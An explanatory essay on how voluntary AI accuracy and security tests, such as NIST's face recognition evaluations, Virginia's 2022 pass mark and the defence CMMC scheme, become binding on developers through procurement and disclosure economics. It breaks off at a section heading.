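# AI testing as a condition of contract: how voluntary standards come to bind developers

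## How a voluntary test comes to bind a company that sells AI

A company that sells AI may have to get its product tested because the law requires it or because customers will not sign a contract without it. Those customers, which include government departments, large companies and insurers, often take the test from a body that has no power to impose it. The practice is much older than AI. In 1894, as Dranove and Jin recount in *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (2010), American fire insurers set up the bureau that became Underwriters Laboratories. It tested electrical fittings for a fee, which gave makers of safe fittings a way to stand out from makers of dangerous ones.

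A recent purchase shows the same thing happening with AI. On 29 May 2026 the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) asked companies for information about software that would match fingerprints, faces, irises and tattoos in Next Generation Identification, its central database of more than a billion records. Suppliers must have published results from voluntary accuracy tests run by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement agency. FedScoop's *FBI looks to beef up its biometric matching capabilities* quotes the FBI as calling those results "a requirement for all vendors". The bureau planned to set a deadline before the end of 2026. According to Biometric Update's *FBI seeks industry input on biometric algorithms for NGI modernization*, the bureau will not consider an algorithm that reaches NIST after the deadline or does not run on NIST's testing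 interface by then. Six months earlier the FBI (2025) had only invited companies to submit.

The May notice was market research, with no contract to award, so no company had yet lost a contract because it lacked a test result. Neither outlet reports a minimum score. The FBI announced a requirement to have been tested, which a company with a poor result would meet.

### The terms

NIST's test is a *voluntary standard*, a published specification or test method that no law requires a firm to follow. Such a standard becomes a *de facto standard* when most sellers follow it because buyers, insurers or competitors put those who don't at a disadvantage. Face recognition seems to be near that point. Biometric Update's *What are NIST evaluation tests for facial recognition algorithms?* describes a NIST evaluation as "table stakes" for many public and private contracts.

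A *de jure requirement* comes from a law or regulation, including one that tells public buyers what they may buy. If Congress told the FBI to buy only tested software, the requirement would be de jure, even though the law would be addressed to the FBI and the seller could still sell elsewhere. A requirement is *economically binding* when a firm could lawfully refuse it but would lose more by refusing than by complying.

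When the seller has to act also matters. A *condition of award* is something a seller must show before it can win the contract, such as the NIST results the FBI demands. A *condition of performance* is something it must do, or allow the buyer to do, once the contract is running. For example, the FBI requires the software to be available 99.95% of the time, and a company that misses that target could lose the contract.

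### What a buyer can ask for

The weakest form of proof is disclosure, where the seller hands over information about its product. The FBI also asks sellers to report their software's false match rate (how often it mistakes two people for the same person) and false non-match rate (how often it fails to match two photographs of the same person). A seller can report accurate figures that come from the photographs on which its software does best.

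An *attestation* is a signed statement by the seller that it meets a requirement, with no outside check. The buyer learns nothing about the product beyond what the seller has already said, but the signature gives the buyer somebody to pursue if the statement turns out to be false.

A buyer can also run a test itself. In *Provision of Facial Recognition Software (FRS) Solution on a Turn-key Basis* (2023), Pakistan's Federal Investigation Agency told bidders to "appear for POC", apparently meaning a proof of concept, a trial in front of the buyer. An advantage is that the trial can use the buyer's own cameras and photographs. But the buyer needs people who know how to test, and the seller may have to repeat the trial for the next customer.

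A *third-party test* measures a product and is run by an organization that neither sells nor buys it. Every product tested faces the same task, so buyers can compare the results. How much they should trust those results depends partly on who pays the tester. Dranove and Jin point to bond rating agencies, which issuers select and pay, and to garages that pass failing cars in smog checks because a reputation for leniency attracts customers. Competition among testers does not reliably solve this problem, because sellers can shop around for the most lenient one.

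The test at the top of the order has a *pass mark*, a score that the product must reach. It is the strongest filter of the five, but it can be less informative than a published score, because a buyer who hears only "passed" cannot tell an excellent product from one that barely passed. *Coarse Grades* reports that Underwriters Laboratories and similar certifiers typically keep the exact results confidential. It also contrasts two American energy labels, the voluntary Energy Star, which indicates only that an appliance met a standard, and the compulsory EnergyGuide, which gives the appliance's energy use.

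### Certifying a company is not testing its product

*Certification* is a formal statement by an outside body that a product, or a company's way of working, meets a standard. Buyers use the word for both, which causes a good deal of confusion. The first tender for face recognition software from Pakistan's Federal Investigation Agency, *Provision of Facial Recognition Software (FRS) Solution on a Turnkey Basis* (2022), set mandatory pass/fail conditions, including that every bidder hold certificates for ISO 9001, ISO 27001 and ISO 14001, the international standards for managing quality, information security and environmental impact.

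An auditor who certifies a company to ISO 9001 examines how the company is run, including who approves releases, how it handles complaints, and whether staff follow its written procedures. The auditor does not test the software on a set of faces and count its errors. A bidder could therefore hold all three certificates and still sell a system that mistakes one brother for another. The Pakistani agency did score the technical proposals separately, so the certificates were not its only safeguard. Certification to ISO 42001, the newer standard for managing AI, is of the same sort.

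Dranove and Jin distinguish inputs, such as training and staffing, from outputs. Their example of certifying inputs is hospital accreditation, and they add that many insurers refuse to pay for treatment at unaccredited hospitals. So a certificate of procedures can bind a seller as tightly as any test, though the buyer learns much less about the product. An advantage is that one audit covers everything a company sells, whereas a test result applies only to the version tested, and developers replace versions of AI software often.

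### The developer's decision

Whether a developer takes a test that nobody can force on it comes down to a comparison. Let *C* be the yearly cost of the test. Let *M* be the yearly margin (revenue minus the cost of supply) on contracts open only to tested sellers, and Δ*p* the increase in the developer's chance of winning them if it takes the test. The developer takes the test when

*C* < Δ*p* × *M*

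Suppose, with invented numbers, that the test costs $400,000 a year and that a tested seller has a 20% chance of winning. Because the test is a condition of award, an untested seller has no chance, so Δ*p* is the full 20 percentage points. A large seller with $5 million of margin at stake can expect $1 million from testing, or $600,000 after paying for the test. A small seller with $1 million at stake can expect only $200,000, half of what the test costs, so it leaves that market. It would need a 40% chance of winning to break even.

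The requirement is economically binding for the large seller, but the small seller finds it cheaper to refuse. The requirement then shuts the small firm out of the contract without changing its product.

Sellers have less reason to take a test if the buyer only invites them to, as the FBI did in 2025, than if the buyer requires the result. If the buyer only gave extra credit for a test, an untested seller might keep a 10% chance of winning. The test would then add 10 percentage points instead of 20, and the large seller's expected gain would fall to $500,000, which is barely worth the trouble.

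The chance of winning can also change. If 20% reflects five equal bidders and two drop out because of the cost of testing, each of the other three has a 33% chance, and the margin at which testing pays falls from $2 million to $1.2 million. NIST publishes its results, so a developer that scores badly may also lose customers who never asked for a test. That expected loss is part of the cost of testing.

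The economists Creane, Jeitschko and Sim describe a further problem for small sellers. When the better products carry certificates, the average quality of the rest falls, which can drive out good producers who did not certify. The economists find that if certification is costly enough, its mere availability can leave society worse off.

Sellers sometimes oppose a test requirement that puts them at a disadvantage. In 2020, companies interested in supplying face recognition to India's police objected to the use of NIST results because some Indian firms had not taken the test, according to Biometric Update's *Biometric facial recognition contracts from Indian government for police and railways*. Local firms resented qualifications that seemed to favour big foreign suppliers, and their resentment led to a revision of the tender, Biometric Update's *India's new law enforcement face biometrics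 RFP* reports. A buyer can drop a condition of award as easily as it adopted it, at least where no law requires the condition.

### How a requirement spreads

Testing is expensive, but a seller can show the result to more buyers at almost no extra cost. If the small seller in the earlier example has three buyers, each with $1 million of margin at stake, and all accept the same result, its expected gain rises to $600,000. The test still costs $400,000, so the seller tests. It then also benefits if a fourth buyer demands the test, because this would keep out rivals that have not paid for one.

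All this depends on the buyers accepting the same test. If they required three different tests at $400,000 each, the small seller would have to pay $1.2 million for the same $600,000, and it would stay out. A common published method therefore matters a great deal to the economics, whether or not it is a good one.

Testing requirements can also reach subcontractors through a *flow-down*, a contract term that obliges the main contractor to impose the same duties on them. For example, a firm that has never dealt with a government might make the face-matching component of a larger system. The company that assembles the system has promised the government tested components, so it must require the firm to have its component tested. If the firm refuses, it loses the order, and it may also lose the assembler's commercial orders if the assembler prefers to stock a single version.

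### When silence counts against a seller

A testing requirement can also spread without a contract clause, if buyers think worse of a seller that shows no test result. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) and *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) set out when buyers should do so.

Grossman imagines a seller with no competitors who sells apples in closed boxes. Buyers know that each box holds between zero and 100 apples and that the seller has counted them. He may be vague, but he may not lie. If he says nothing, a sensible buyer concludes that the box is empty, because if it held three apples he could have said "at least three" and charged more. If he says "at least six", the buyer concludes that there are exactly six. The seller gains nothing by being vague, so he might as well state the number.

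With several sellers, the reasoning applies to each in turn, from the highest score down, in a process economists call unraveling. Suppose five developers know their scores on a test to be 90, 80, 70, 60 and 50 (these figures are also invented), and buyers pay according to the score they expect. If everyone keeps quiet, buyers expect 70, so the developer with 90 publishes. The remaining four average 65, so the developer with 80 publishes too. The average of those still silent then drops to 60 and later to 55, until only the developer with 50 is left, with nothing to gain by publishing.

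Milgrom proves a more general version. His salesman holds several pieces of data about a product of quality θ and may conceal any of them, but may not misreport. Write *x* for the data and *r*(*x*) for what he reports. He could always have shown everything, so his report must leave the buyer with an estimate at least as high as the full data would:

E[θ | *x*] ≤ E[θ | *r*(*x*)] for every *x*

However, a buyer who understands how salesmen behave is not fooled on average. Averaged over all the data a salesman might hold, both sides of the inequality equal the mean quality of the product. Since one side is never smaller than the other, the two must be equal whatever data the salesman holds, so he gains nothing by concealing any of it. Milgrom calls the buyer's attitude "extreme skepticism".

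The logic is hard to fault, so everything hangs on the premises, and for AI products most of them are shaky.

Grossman's argument assumes that sellers cannot lie. He has in mind claims that an outsider can check later at no cost, such as the weight of a diamond. A doctor's claim to be the best ulcer specialist in the world cannot be checked this way. "Our model is safe" is more like the doctor's claim than the diamond's weight, so attesting to it does not help much.

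Disclosure must also be free for silence to be a reliable sign of bad quality. Dranove and Jin explain that when disclosure costs money, only sellers above some threshold of quality disclose. The threshold can equally be one of size. In the $400,000 example, a buyer would be wrong to infer bad quality from the small seller's silence.

For voluntary disclosure to work, sellers must know their own quality, and buyers must know that they do. If some sellers have never measured their quality, sellers with bad results can stay silent and pass as untested, a point that *Certification Design with Common Values* traces to a 1985 paper by the accounting scholar Ronald Dye. Buyers can't tell a developer that never took the test from one that took it privately and failed. A law that forces sellers to publish their results may make matters worse, because sellers can respond by not testing. Dranove and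 Jin give the example of a drug company that cuts back its studies of side effects. A buyer can prevent this by requiring the test itself.

Milgrom cautions that his proof assumes the buyer can tell when the salesman is holding something back. In a variant where the buyer can take in only a few of the salesman's many results, the salesman picks the most favourable ones. A developer with forty benchmark scores but room for only six on its launch page is in much the same position.

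The argument also holds only if all buyers agree on a single scale of quality. A police force may care most about missed matches, and a shop about false alarms. Dranove and Jin note that requiring firms to disclose one dimension of quality can lead them to invest in it and neglect the others, so a test can raise a product's score while making the product worse.

Finally, buyers must infer that a seller who withholds a test result probably has a bad one. Jin, Luca and Martin (2015), in *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?*, tested this kind of inference with a simple laboratory game. One player saw a secret number from 1 to 5 and could either report it truthfully or report nothing. The other player then guessed the number. The first player earned more when the guess was higher, and the second earned more when it was more accurate. In theory, the first player reports every number above 1, and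 the second guesses 1 when no number is reported.

People played 45 rounds, swapping roles at random, and never reached the outcome the theory predicts. Guessers who saw a blank screen guessed too high, and the players with the secret number took advantage by withholding it more often than predicted. Telling the guessers the average number that others had chosen to report made no difference. Telling them what share of players had reported each number improved their guesses, and disclosure rose too. Procurement officers buy professionally and may be harder to fool, but the experiment did not test this.

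When a NIST result is a condition of award, nobody at the FBI has to work out why a company lacks one. The rule leads to the same answer that Grossman's buyer would have reached by inference. It is cruder than that inference because it makes no distinction between a company that could not afford the test, one that never thought of taking it and one that is hiding a very bad score.

### Governing AI through buyers, insurers and investors

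Could pressure of this kind do some of the work that people usually expect from regulation? Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025), in *AI Governance through Markets*, argue that it could, through insurance, auditing, procurement and investors' due diligence (the checks an investor makes before committing money). Their starting point is that companies hold back from AI because they cannot judge its risks. They value an AI investment as

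RAV = E(*X*) − λσ(*X*)

where RAV is the risk-adjusted value, E(*X*) the expected return, σ(*X*) the standard deviation of that return, and λ a measure of how much the buyer dislikes uncertainty. Put in some invented figures: an expected return of $10 million, a standard deviation of $4 million and a λ of 1 give a value of $6 million. If a test narrows the buyer's uncertainty to $2 million, the value rises to $8 million. A seller can therefore earn more by supplying evidence. It can do so without touching the product, which is worth remembering whenever someone says that a testing requirement makes AI safer.

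Each of the four channels affects the seller's income. Insurers charge more for bad risks or decline to cover them, and large buyers write conditions into contracts. Auditors check the seller's claims, and investors put their money elsewhere if they dislike what they find. All of them need comparable information, so Tomei and colleagues want developers to disclose the same things in the same form, including the sources of their training data, spending on safety work and the results of adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make the system fail).

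The evidence for the argument comes mostly from other industries. Owners of commercial buildings replaced their roofs when insurance premiums rose. Zoom, the video-call company, hired two security firms after critics faulted its encryption, and then improved the encryption. These cases show firms responding to money and reputation. The comparison with the US Food and Drug Administration's clearance process for medical devices fits less well, because the law keeps uncleared devices off the market and hospitals' purchasing power has little to do with it.

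Tomei and colleagues do not claim that markets alone can protect society, and they list several serious difficulties. Insurers struggle to assess opaque models. Many products rest on the same few underlying models, so one fault could bring claims from many customers at once. Firms may also engage in "safety washing", similar to the greenwashing that spread while investment funds had no common environmental measures. Standard disclosures are meant to prevent this, but they are only as reliable as the figures in them, and the paper cites a study that counted 43 questionable practices in how researchers report AI performance.

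Cost is the limit most relevant to testing. Tomei and colleagues accept that the expense of meeting defence procurement rules can keep firms out and weaken competition. They cite research in which a 200% increase in compliance costs turns a start-up's 13% operating margin into a 7% loss, and conclude that the burden of disclosure should depend on the firm's size. A buyer could apply that to testing by paying for the test or by accepting a cheaper one for small contracts.

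A harder problem with the formula is that E(*X*) is the buyer's own expected return, which, as Tomei and colleagues acknowledge, excludes harm to outsiders unless somebody deliberately includes it. A buyer therefore asks for tests that protect the buyer. A person whom a face-matching system wrongly picks out as a suspect has signed no contract with its developer and had no say in which errors the test would count.

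## Face recognition and the NIST accuracy tests

No law requires developers to submit face recognition software to NIST's accuracy tests, but 99 developers had algorithms in the 2019 round. Two government buyers have since made a NIST result a condition of doing business with them. Virginia did so in a 2022 statute that set a pass mark, and the FBI announced its own requirement in 2026. Virginia's rule has lapsed, and the state's police hardly used face recognition while it was in force.

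### How NIST runs the test

NIST started the programme in 2000 and long ran it as the Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT). It later split the programme in two, according to NIST's *Face Technology Evaluations* (2016). The part that deals with identity is now the Face Recognition Technology Evaluation (FRTE), which covers two tasks. In one-to-one verification, the software decides whether two photographs show the same person, as at a passport gate. In one-to-many identification, it searches a database for the person in a photograph, which is what a detective usually needs.

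Any organization in the world may enter NIST's face recognition tests at any time, though it must wait four months between submissions. NIST charges no fee, unlike the $400,000 test in the earlier example. The developer must still pay its own engineers to fit the software to NIST's specifications.

Under NIST's *Application and Agreement to Participate in the Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT)* (2021), the developer submits compiled software, which NIST can run without seeing the source code. NIST runs it on photographs that the developer does not have, many of them from government files. Chuck Romine, then head of NIST's information technology laboratory, named the State Department, the Department of Homeland Security and the FBI as sources in his February 2020 testimony to Congress, *Facial Recognition Technology (FRT)*. The rules forbid the software from learning from the photographs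 during the test.

NIST publishes all the results with the developers' names. A developer may withdraw without leaving a record only before NIST receives its software, so it cannot do badly on the test and then appear untested. That closes one gap in the theory of voluntary disclosure, but a developer can still run its own trials first and decide not to submit its software if they go badly.

NIST tests only the algorithm, and it accepts prototypes that are not for sale. A buyer therefore has to check that the product contains the algorithm that received the score. Developers may advertise their results, but only if they state that NIST does not endorse the product.

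### True positives, false matches and the threshold

Face recognition software compares two photographs and gives them a similarity score. The *threshold* is the lowest score that counts as a match. A *true positive* is a match between two photographs of the same person, and a *false match* (Romine calls it a false positive) is a match between photographs of two different people.

Take ten pairs of photographs that show the same person, with made-up scores of 95, 92, 90, 88, 85, 81, 77, 72, 64 and 51. Ten more pairs show different people and score 70, 58, 45, 40, 33, 30, 22, 18, 12 and 5. The results depend on where the user puts the threshold:

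| Threshold | True positives out of 10 | False matches out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 75 | 7 | 0 |
| 60 | 9 | 1 |
| 50 | 10 | 2 |
| 0 | 10 | 10 |

The software is the same in every row. Anyone can raise the true positive rate to 100% by lowering the threshold, but this also produces more false matches, so a true positive rate means little without the false match rate at the same threshold.

False matches also add up when the software searches a database. At a rate of one false match per 100,000 comparisons, a search of a million photographs turns up ten wrong people on average. If the person being searched for isn't in the database, every match is false.

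### Virginia puts the test into law

In 2021 Virginia's legislature barred local and campus police from buying or using face recognition unless a statute expressly allowed it, according to the Virginia Public Access Project's bill summary (2021). The next year, the Virginia General Assembly's *Facial recognition technology; authorized uses* (2022) let local, campus and state police use the technology for 14 purposes, such as identifying a suspect, a victim or a missing person. Virginia was the first state to require a NIST evaluation of face recognition software for police, according to *Virginia's New Rules for Facial Recognition and What They Mean* (2022) by the Security Industry Association, the trade body for security companies.

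Under the Code of Virginia's *Facial recognition technology; authorized uses*, the state's purchasing division "shall not approve any facial recognition technology unless it has been evaluated by" NIST. The algorithms must also have shown "at least 98 percent true positives" on at least one relevant dataset, and "minimal performance variations across demographics" such as race, skin tone, ethnicity and gender. Vendors had to supply new NIST benchmarks every year to stay approved.

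This requirement legally bound the purchasing division and the police. A developer that wanted Virginia's business needed the first NIST result to win a contract and the yearly updates to fulfill it.

The statute doesn't specify a false match rate, so, read literally, it would allow the software in the bottom row of the table above, which matches everybody with everybody. Whether the 98% is meaningful therefore depends on which of NIST's figures the purchasing division uses.

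The division explained its choice in the Virginia Department of General Services' *DPS Directive* (2025), which it sent to police chiefs and sheriffs on 30 June 2025. Every approved algorithm had reached 98% on at least three datasets in NIST's one-to-many evaluation or at least five in the one-to-one evaluation. This is stricter than the statute, which required only one dataset, but looser about relevance, because the directive does not specify which datasets count. An algorithm could be approved on one-to-one results alone, which test the kind of matching done at a passport gate, and police could then use it to search for an unknown suspect.

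The false match problem is only partly solved. NIST's one-to-one tables hold the false match rate fixed, so reaching 98% on them is a real achievement. For one-to-many searches, the heading of Virginia's list cites results at "R=1, T=0", NIST's notation for rank one and threshold zero. The software succeeds if the right person comes first in the list of candidates, however low the score. This figure comes from searches for people who are in the database, so it doesn't measure how often the software will give police a stranger when the right person is missing.

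The directive also sets no number for "minimal" variation. The Virginia Commonwealth's Attorneys' Services Council's *2026 Legislative Update* (2026), a summary for prosecutors and police, describes the act as requiring 98% true positives across all demographic groups, a much stronger rule than the one the legislature passed.

The directive lists 15 algorithms from ten developers:

| Developer | Approved versions |
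|---|---|
| Idemia | 010 and 011 |
| Corsight AI | 000 and 003 |
| Innovatrics | 012 and 014 |
| Gemalto Cogent | 007 and 008 |
| Griaule | 001 and 002 |
| Clearview AI | 001 |
| Mukh Technologies | 004 |
| 3Divi | 007 |
| Gorilla Technology | 009 |
| AFIS and Biometrics Consulting | 000 |

A police force that wanted a different algorithm could ask the division in writing to review it. Police also had to confirm with the vendor that the algorithm in their product was the one that met the accuracy thresholds. Updates can complicate this check. The Virginia Department of Criminal Justice Services' *Use of Facial Recognition Technology by Virginia Law Enforcement Agencies* (2025) records that the supplier of a State Police system updated its algorithm automatically during routine maintenance. The department's annual report named version RankOne-014 for 2022 and RankOne-015 for 2024.

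### The law expired in July 2026

Virginia's 98% rule is no longer in force. The 2022 act was set to expire on 1 July 2026, and the legislature seems not to have extended it. Neither the Attorneys' Services Council nor Virginia State Police's *Selected Acts of the 2026 Virginia General Assembly* (2026) lists a new act on face recognition.

The 17 July 2026 version of the Code of Virginia's *Facial recognition technology; approval; penalty* again forbids campus police to buy or deploy the technology unless a statute expressly authorizes it. The 2021 ban covered local police on the same terms, so the restored ban should apply to them too.

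The 2021 ban never applied to the State Police, and the section that imposed the NIST requirement on them was part of the 2022 act and expired with it. The State Police can now apparently buy software that NIST has never tested, while a developer with an excellent NIST score cannot sell to a town's police department.

### The FBI asks for a result and sets no score

The FBI set its requirement as a buyer, so no expiry date like Virginia's applies to it. The bureau had sent out two similar requests for information in January and December 2025, FedScoop reports. The latest request describes an average of 4,800 face searches a month, a small part of a workload that also includes millions of fingerprint records.

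Without a pass mark, the FBI has to judge the test results itself. It can weigh false matches against misses and expect more as the software improves, whereas Virginia's 98% pass mark would have stayed the same until the legislature changed it. A rejected seller also has less basis for challenging the decision, since no published score entitles anyone to a contract.

The test suits the FBI better than it suits most other buyers, because the bureau supplied the 26 million mugshots that NIST used in 2018. Developers that tune their software to the test are also tuning it to the kind of pictures the FBI keeps. But the photograph an agent wants to identify may be of much lower quality.

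### Did buyers make the software better?

Romine told Congress that face recognition algorithms from 16 organizations in the 2013 test were significantly better than those of 2010, and that the gains between 2013 and 2018 were far larger. In 2018 NIST tested 127 algorithms from 39 companies and one university on photographs of 12 million people. The most accurate failed in only about 0.25 percent of searches, and the failures involved photographs taken many years apart or people with injuries. Other developers' algorithms did much worse.

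Romine attributes the gains to deep convolutional neural networks, programs that learn from examples which patterns in an image matter. Developers added these networks to older methods or replaced the older methods with them. Romine also credits better mugshots, which resulted from portrait standards that NIST first developed in the late 1990s.

Virginia's requirement dates from 2022 and the FBI's from 2026, so neither can have caused improvements that NIST had measured by 2018. Less formal pressure may have played a part. Federal agencies were already using NIST's results to decide where face recognition would work, and developers knew that customers could read them. Participation grew from 16 organizations in 2013 to 40 in 2018 and 99 in 2019, although the 2019 study also included one-to-one algorithms. This growth could equally be because a good score helps to win business or because neural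 networks made it easier for new firms to build a decent product. Telling the two apart would require a comparison with similar software whose buyers had no public scores, which NIST's figures do not provide.

Virginia's pass mark was too low to make the leading developers improve. It allowed an algorithm to miss 2% of the time, eight times the miss rate that the best algorithm had achieved on mugshots four years earlier. A mark that low can keep the police from buying weak software, which is useful given the wide range of accuracy NIST found, but it does not improve the software that developers make.

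### Differences between demographic groups

NIST's main study of demographic differences, in December 2019, covered 189 algorithms and 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people. In one-to-one matching, false match rates often differed between groups by a factor of ten, and sometimes by more than a hundred, while rates of missed matches often differed by a factor of less than three.

False matches were more common for women than for men, for the old and the young than for the middle-aged, and for Asian, African American and Native American faces than for white ones. In one-to-many searches, most algorithms produced more false matches for women and African Americans, particularly African American women. Romine pointed out that a false match in such a search could lead to a false accusation. Some of the most accurate algorithms had similar false match rates for all these groups.

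Virginia's pass mark has a serious flaw. It is based on true positives, so it measures missed matches, the error on which the groups differ least. An algorithm could find 98% of true matches in each of two groups but make one false match per 100,000 comparisons in the first group and one per 1,000 in the second. It would get the same mark for both, although an innocent person in the second group would be a hundred times as likely to be falsely matched in any one comparison. Only the clause about minimal variation could rule out such an algorithm, and nobody had set a numerical limit for it.

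A numerical limit on the gap in false matches between demographic groups might well have helped. Some algorithms from Asian developers showed no dramatic difference in false matches between Asian and white faces in one-to-one tests. Romine suggested that the training photographs could explain this, though NIST had not studied the cause. If he is right, developers can narrow the gap by changing their training data, and a limit would give them a commercial reason to do so.

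### High scores on mugshots, blurry pictures in practice

Alison Powers, director of policy at the Virginia Indigent Defense Commission, which oversees the state's public defenders, objects that the accuracy tests do not reflect real-world conditions. She told VPM News that many algorithms score very high when comparing one mugshot with another, but that problems arise when one of the images is blurry. Crime scene pictures often lack the good lighting and front-facing pose of a mugshot.

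The Security Industry Association, whose members sell this equipment, replies that NIST's "Investigation Performance" tests use images of varying quality and databases of up to 12 million images, at least as large as most police forces would ever search. Romine's testimony partly supports this: the 2018 test compared results on mugshots with results on poorer images, and NIST finished a separate evaluation on faces in video in 2017. In 2022 Congress told NIST to add more varied settings to its test photographs.

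This answers the criticism of NIST better than the criticism of Virginia. NIST may have had suitable tests, but the purchasing division did not require them, and an algorithm could reach 98% on five sets of good photographs compared one-to-one without being tested on a blurry one. The association concedes that NIST did not set up the programme to certify an accuracy standard. The division could have fixed much of this by naming the datasets closest to police work.

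The statute's 98% requirement applies to true positives, so an algorithm that just meets it fails to find 2% of the people it should find. The statute set no limit on how many innocent people an algorithm could pick out. Gilligan (2022) gets this arithmetic slightly wrong in *Virginia's Facial Recognition Technology Bill Gives Local Law Enforcement Too Much Leeway*, warning that a 98% requirement could still permit many misidentifications and citing Florida, where an error rate of 0.1% might put eight people a month under wrongful investigation. Her worry is still justified, and the 98% figure arguably gave people more reassurance than it should have.

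Even with a perfectly chosen dataset, a test of the algorithm would leave out the person using it. Virginia's directive warned police that fair results also depend on trained examiners and sound investigative practice. In research that Romine described, the best identifications came from people and software working together. An examiner may catch the software's mistake or be swayed by it, and a test of the algorithm alone cannot show which happens more often.

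### What Virginia's police did with the approved software

The 2022 act might have supplied some of the missing evidence. It required police to record their searches, the demographics of the people they searched for and the number of cases that leads from the software helped to close. The Department of Criminal Justice Services was to analyse the data and report its findings, including accuracy across demographic groups, by November 2025.

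No police force reported using face recognition in 2023 or 2024, so there was nothing to analyse. The department then surveyed 199 local and campus forces and got 154 usable answers. Only three forces said they had used the technology. Two had not reported it because they wanted to protect current investigations, as the law allowed, and the third had not known that it was supposed to report.

Of the 151 forces that had not used face recognition, 132 had never considered it. Forces could give more than one reason. They cited lack of money 67 times and lack of staff 37 times, and 57 said they had never thought of it. Only eight answers mentioned difficulty in complying with the state's policy or reporting rules. The survey did not offer the approved list as a possible reason, so it cannot show whether the NIST requirement put anybody off, but money appears to have mattered far more. One force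 called the legal position "a moving target" and would not spend taxpayers' money while the legislature might change course, and the act did later expire.

The State Police reported no searches from 2022 to 2024 and gave up their system in March 2024. Virginia State Police's *Facial Recognition Technology Annual Report 2025* (2026) again reports zero queries. Police in the city of Bristol, however, started a programme on 1 June 2025 under 27 pages of rules, according to Biometric Update's *Virginia police dept launches facial recognition program under strict oversight*. If the 2021 ban now applies to local police again, Bristol would have had to stop its programme 13 months after starting it.

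Virginia's requirement is therefore unlikely to have changed any developer's behaviour. The state's police buy almost no face recognition software, so Virginia has very little influence over how developers make it. In the earlier formula, *M*, the margin on contracts open only to tested sellers, was close to zero. Ten developers still ended up on the approved list, most likely because they had entered NIST's test for the sake of other customers, and Virginia could use their results for free.

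The requirement also produced no evidence on how the approved algorithms perform in police work. A retired police officer told legislators in 2022 that forces in northern Virginia had used face recognition in thousands of cases before the ban, with no misidentifications. Nobody has been able to check that claim against the records the act was meant to create.

### NIST's new test for other kinds of AI

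In July 2026 NIST launched the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), a programme that applies much the same method more widely. The road map that NIST (2026) published on 24 July describes voluntary testing on data that NIST keeps private, so that a model cannot score well merely because its developer trained it on the test questions. NIST says that in the first three tasks, large vision language models, which work with both pictures and text, will analyse images from quantum science, genomics and public safety. Defense One (2026) reported that NIST planned to start the first evaluations in August 2026.

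No buyer appears to require an AITE result yet. NIST's *AITE Overview* lists the programme's aims as providing a neutral third party, using unpublished data and measuring the state of the art, and it does not mention purchasing. The programme is also separate from NIST's work on how government agencies should evaluate language models. But the face recognition test was 22 years old when Virginia wrote it into law, so a few months without a mandate are little evidence that AITE won't get one.

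AITE could be more useful to buyers than the face test was to Virginia's police, because outside organizations can supply the test data, provided it is original and unpublished and comes with a "meaningful" task. A police force that doubts whether a score on good photographs applies to its own work could offer NIST a set of its own blurry ones, then ask sellers how their systems scored on them.

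## Security certification for US defence and cloud contractors

The US Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, has spent about ten years trying to get its contractors to prove that they protect its information. At first it accepted their own assurances. It then planned, under the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) programme, to require an outside assessment before a company could win many of its contracts. It suspended that plan on 13 July 2026, and the phase due on 10 November did not begin.

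CMMC certifies a company's computer systems and how its staff run them, but does not test the radar or software it sells. The programme still matters to AI developers because Congress has told the Defense Department to build its security rules for AI on existing frameworks of this kind.

### From a promise to a score

NIST's Special Publication 800-171 (SP 800-171) lists security requirements for companies that hold "controlled unclassified information", meaning sensitive government material that is not secret, such as the drawings for an aircraft part. The version in force has 110 requirements, which include limiting who can log in, asking for a second proof of identity and keeping records of what users do. The publication is voluntary on its own, but the Department of Defense made it a contractual duty through a clause, DFARS 252.204-7012, which gave contractors until the end of 2017 to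 comply. The clause has a flow-down provision that extends this duty to subcontractors, so a machine shop that receives those drawings from a main contractor must protect them to the same standard.

Contractors simply attested that they complied. *Putting Teeth into AI Risk Management* (Schoemaker, 2024) describes a 2019 audit of nine contractors that were failing to meet many of the controls, including some of the most basic. Nine firms are too few to show how common the problem was, but their failures showed that attestation was weak evidence of compliance. MITRE (2024), a non-profit that runs research centres for the government, cited intrusions since 2017 in calling independent audits "a fundamental necessity".

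Congress had already told the department to produce a consistent framework by February 2020, according to the Federal Register (2024). An interim rule that took effect that November required contractors to score themselves against SP 800-171 and file the result before they could win a contract involving sensitive information. A company starts with 110 points and loses five, three or one for each requirement it fails to meet, depending on how much the failure matters. The lowest possible score is −203.

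The department assigned low confidence to a self-assessed score, medium confidence if its own officials had read the security plan and interviewed the contractor, and high confidence if they had inspected the site. The rule set no pass mark, so a contractor could file a very low score and remain eligible, much as a developer with a poor NIST result could satisfy the FBI's notice.

### The levels and who assesses them

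The department had meanwhile designed a much stricter scheme, CMMC, whose first version would have required most suppliers to pass an outside assessment before they could bid. Schoemaker reports that suppliers and government agencies objected to the bureaucracy and to the use of private auditors, and the department backed down. Its revised plan, announced in November 2021, cut the number of suppliers needing an audit by about 65%, from 221,286 to 78,085.

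The revised programme has three levels:

| Level | What the contractor handles | Requirements | Who assesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary contract information not meant for the public | 15 basic safeguards | The contractor itself, every year |
| 2 | Controlled unclassified information | The 110 in SP 800-171 | The contractor itself for some contracts, a private assessor for most, every three years |
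| 3 | The most sensitive unclassified information | Level 2 plus 24 more | Government assessors, every three years |

At every level, a senior person at the company must also confirm each year that it still complies. At Level 2, a contractor that scores at least 88 out of 110 can win a contract with gaps remaining, provided they are minor and it fixes them within 180 days.

The private assessors need authorization from the Cyber AB, the programme's accreditation body. Each contractor chooses and pays its own assessor. Dranove and Jin warned about this arrangement in bond ratings and smog checks, although here an assessor that is too lenient risks losing its authorization.

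Two regulations give the programme legal force. One set out the levels in December 2024, and the other allowed officials to write them into contracts from November 2025, as Purdue MEP's *Understanding the CMMC Phase-In Plan* explains. This makes CMMC a de jure requirement, even though a company that does not want defence work can ignore it. The department planned to introduce it over three years:

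| Phase | Planned start | Main new condition of award | Position after July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 November 2025 | Self-assessment at Level 1 or 2 | In force |
| 2 | 10 November 2026 | Outside assessment at Level 2 | Suspended |
| 3 | November 2027 | Government assessment at Level 3 | Suspended |
| 4 | November 2028 | Full use across contracts | Suspended |

### Why the outside assessments stopped

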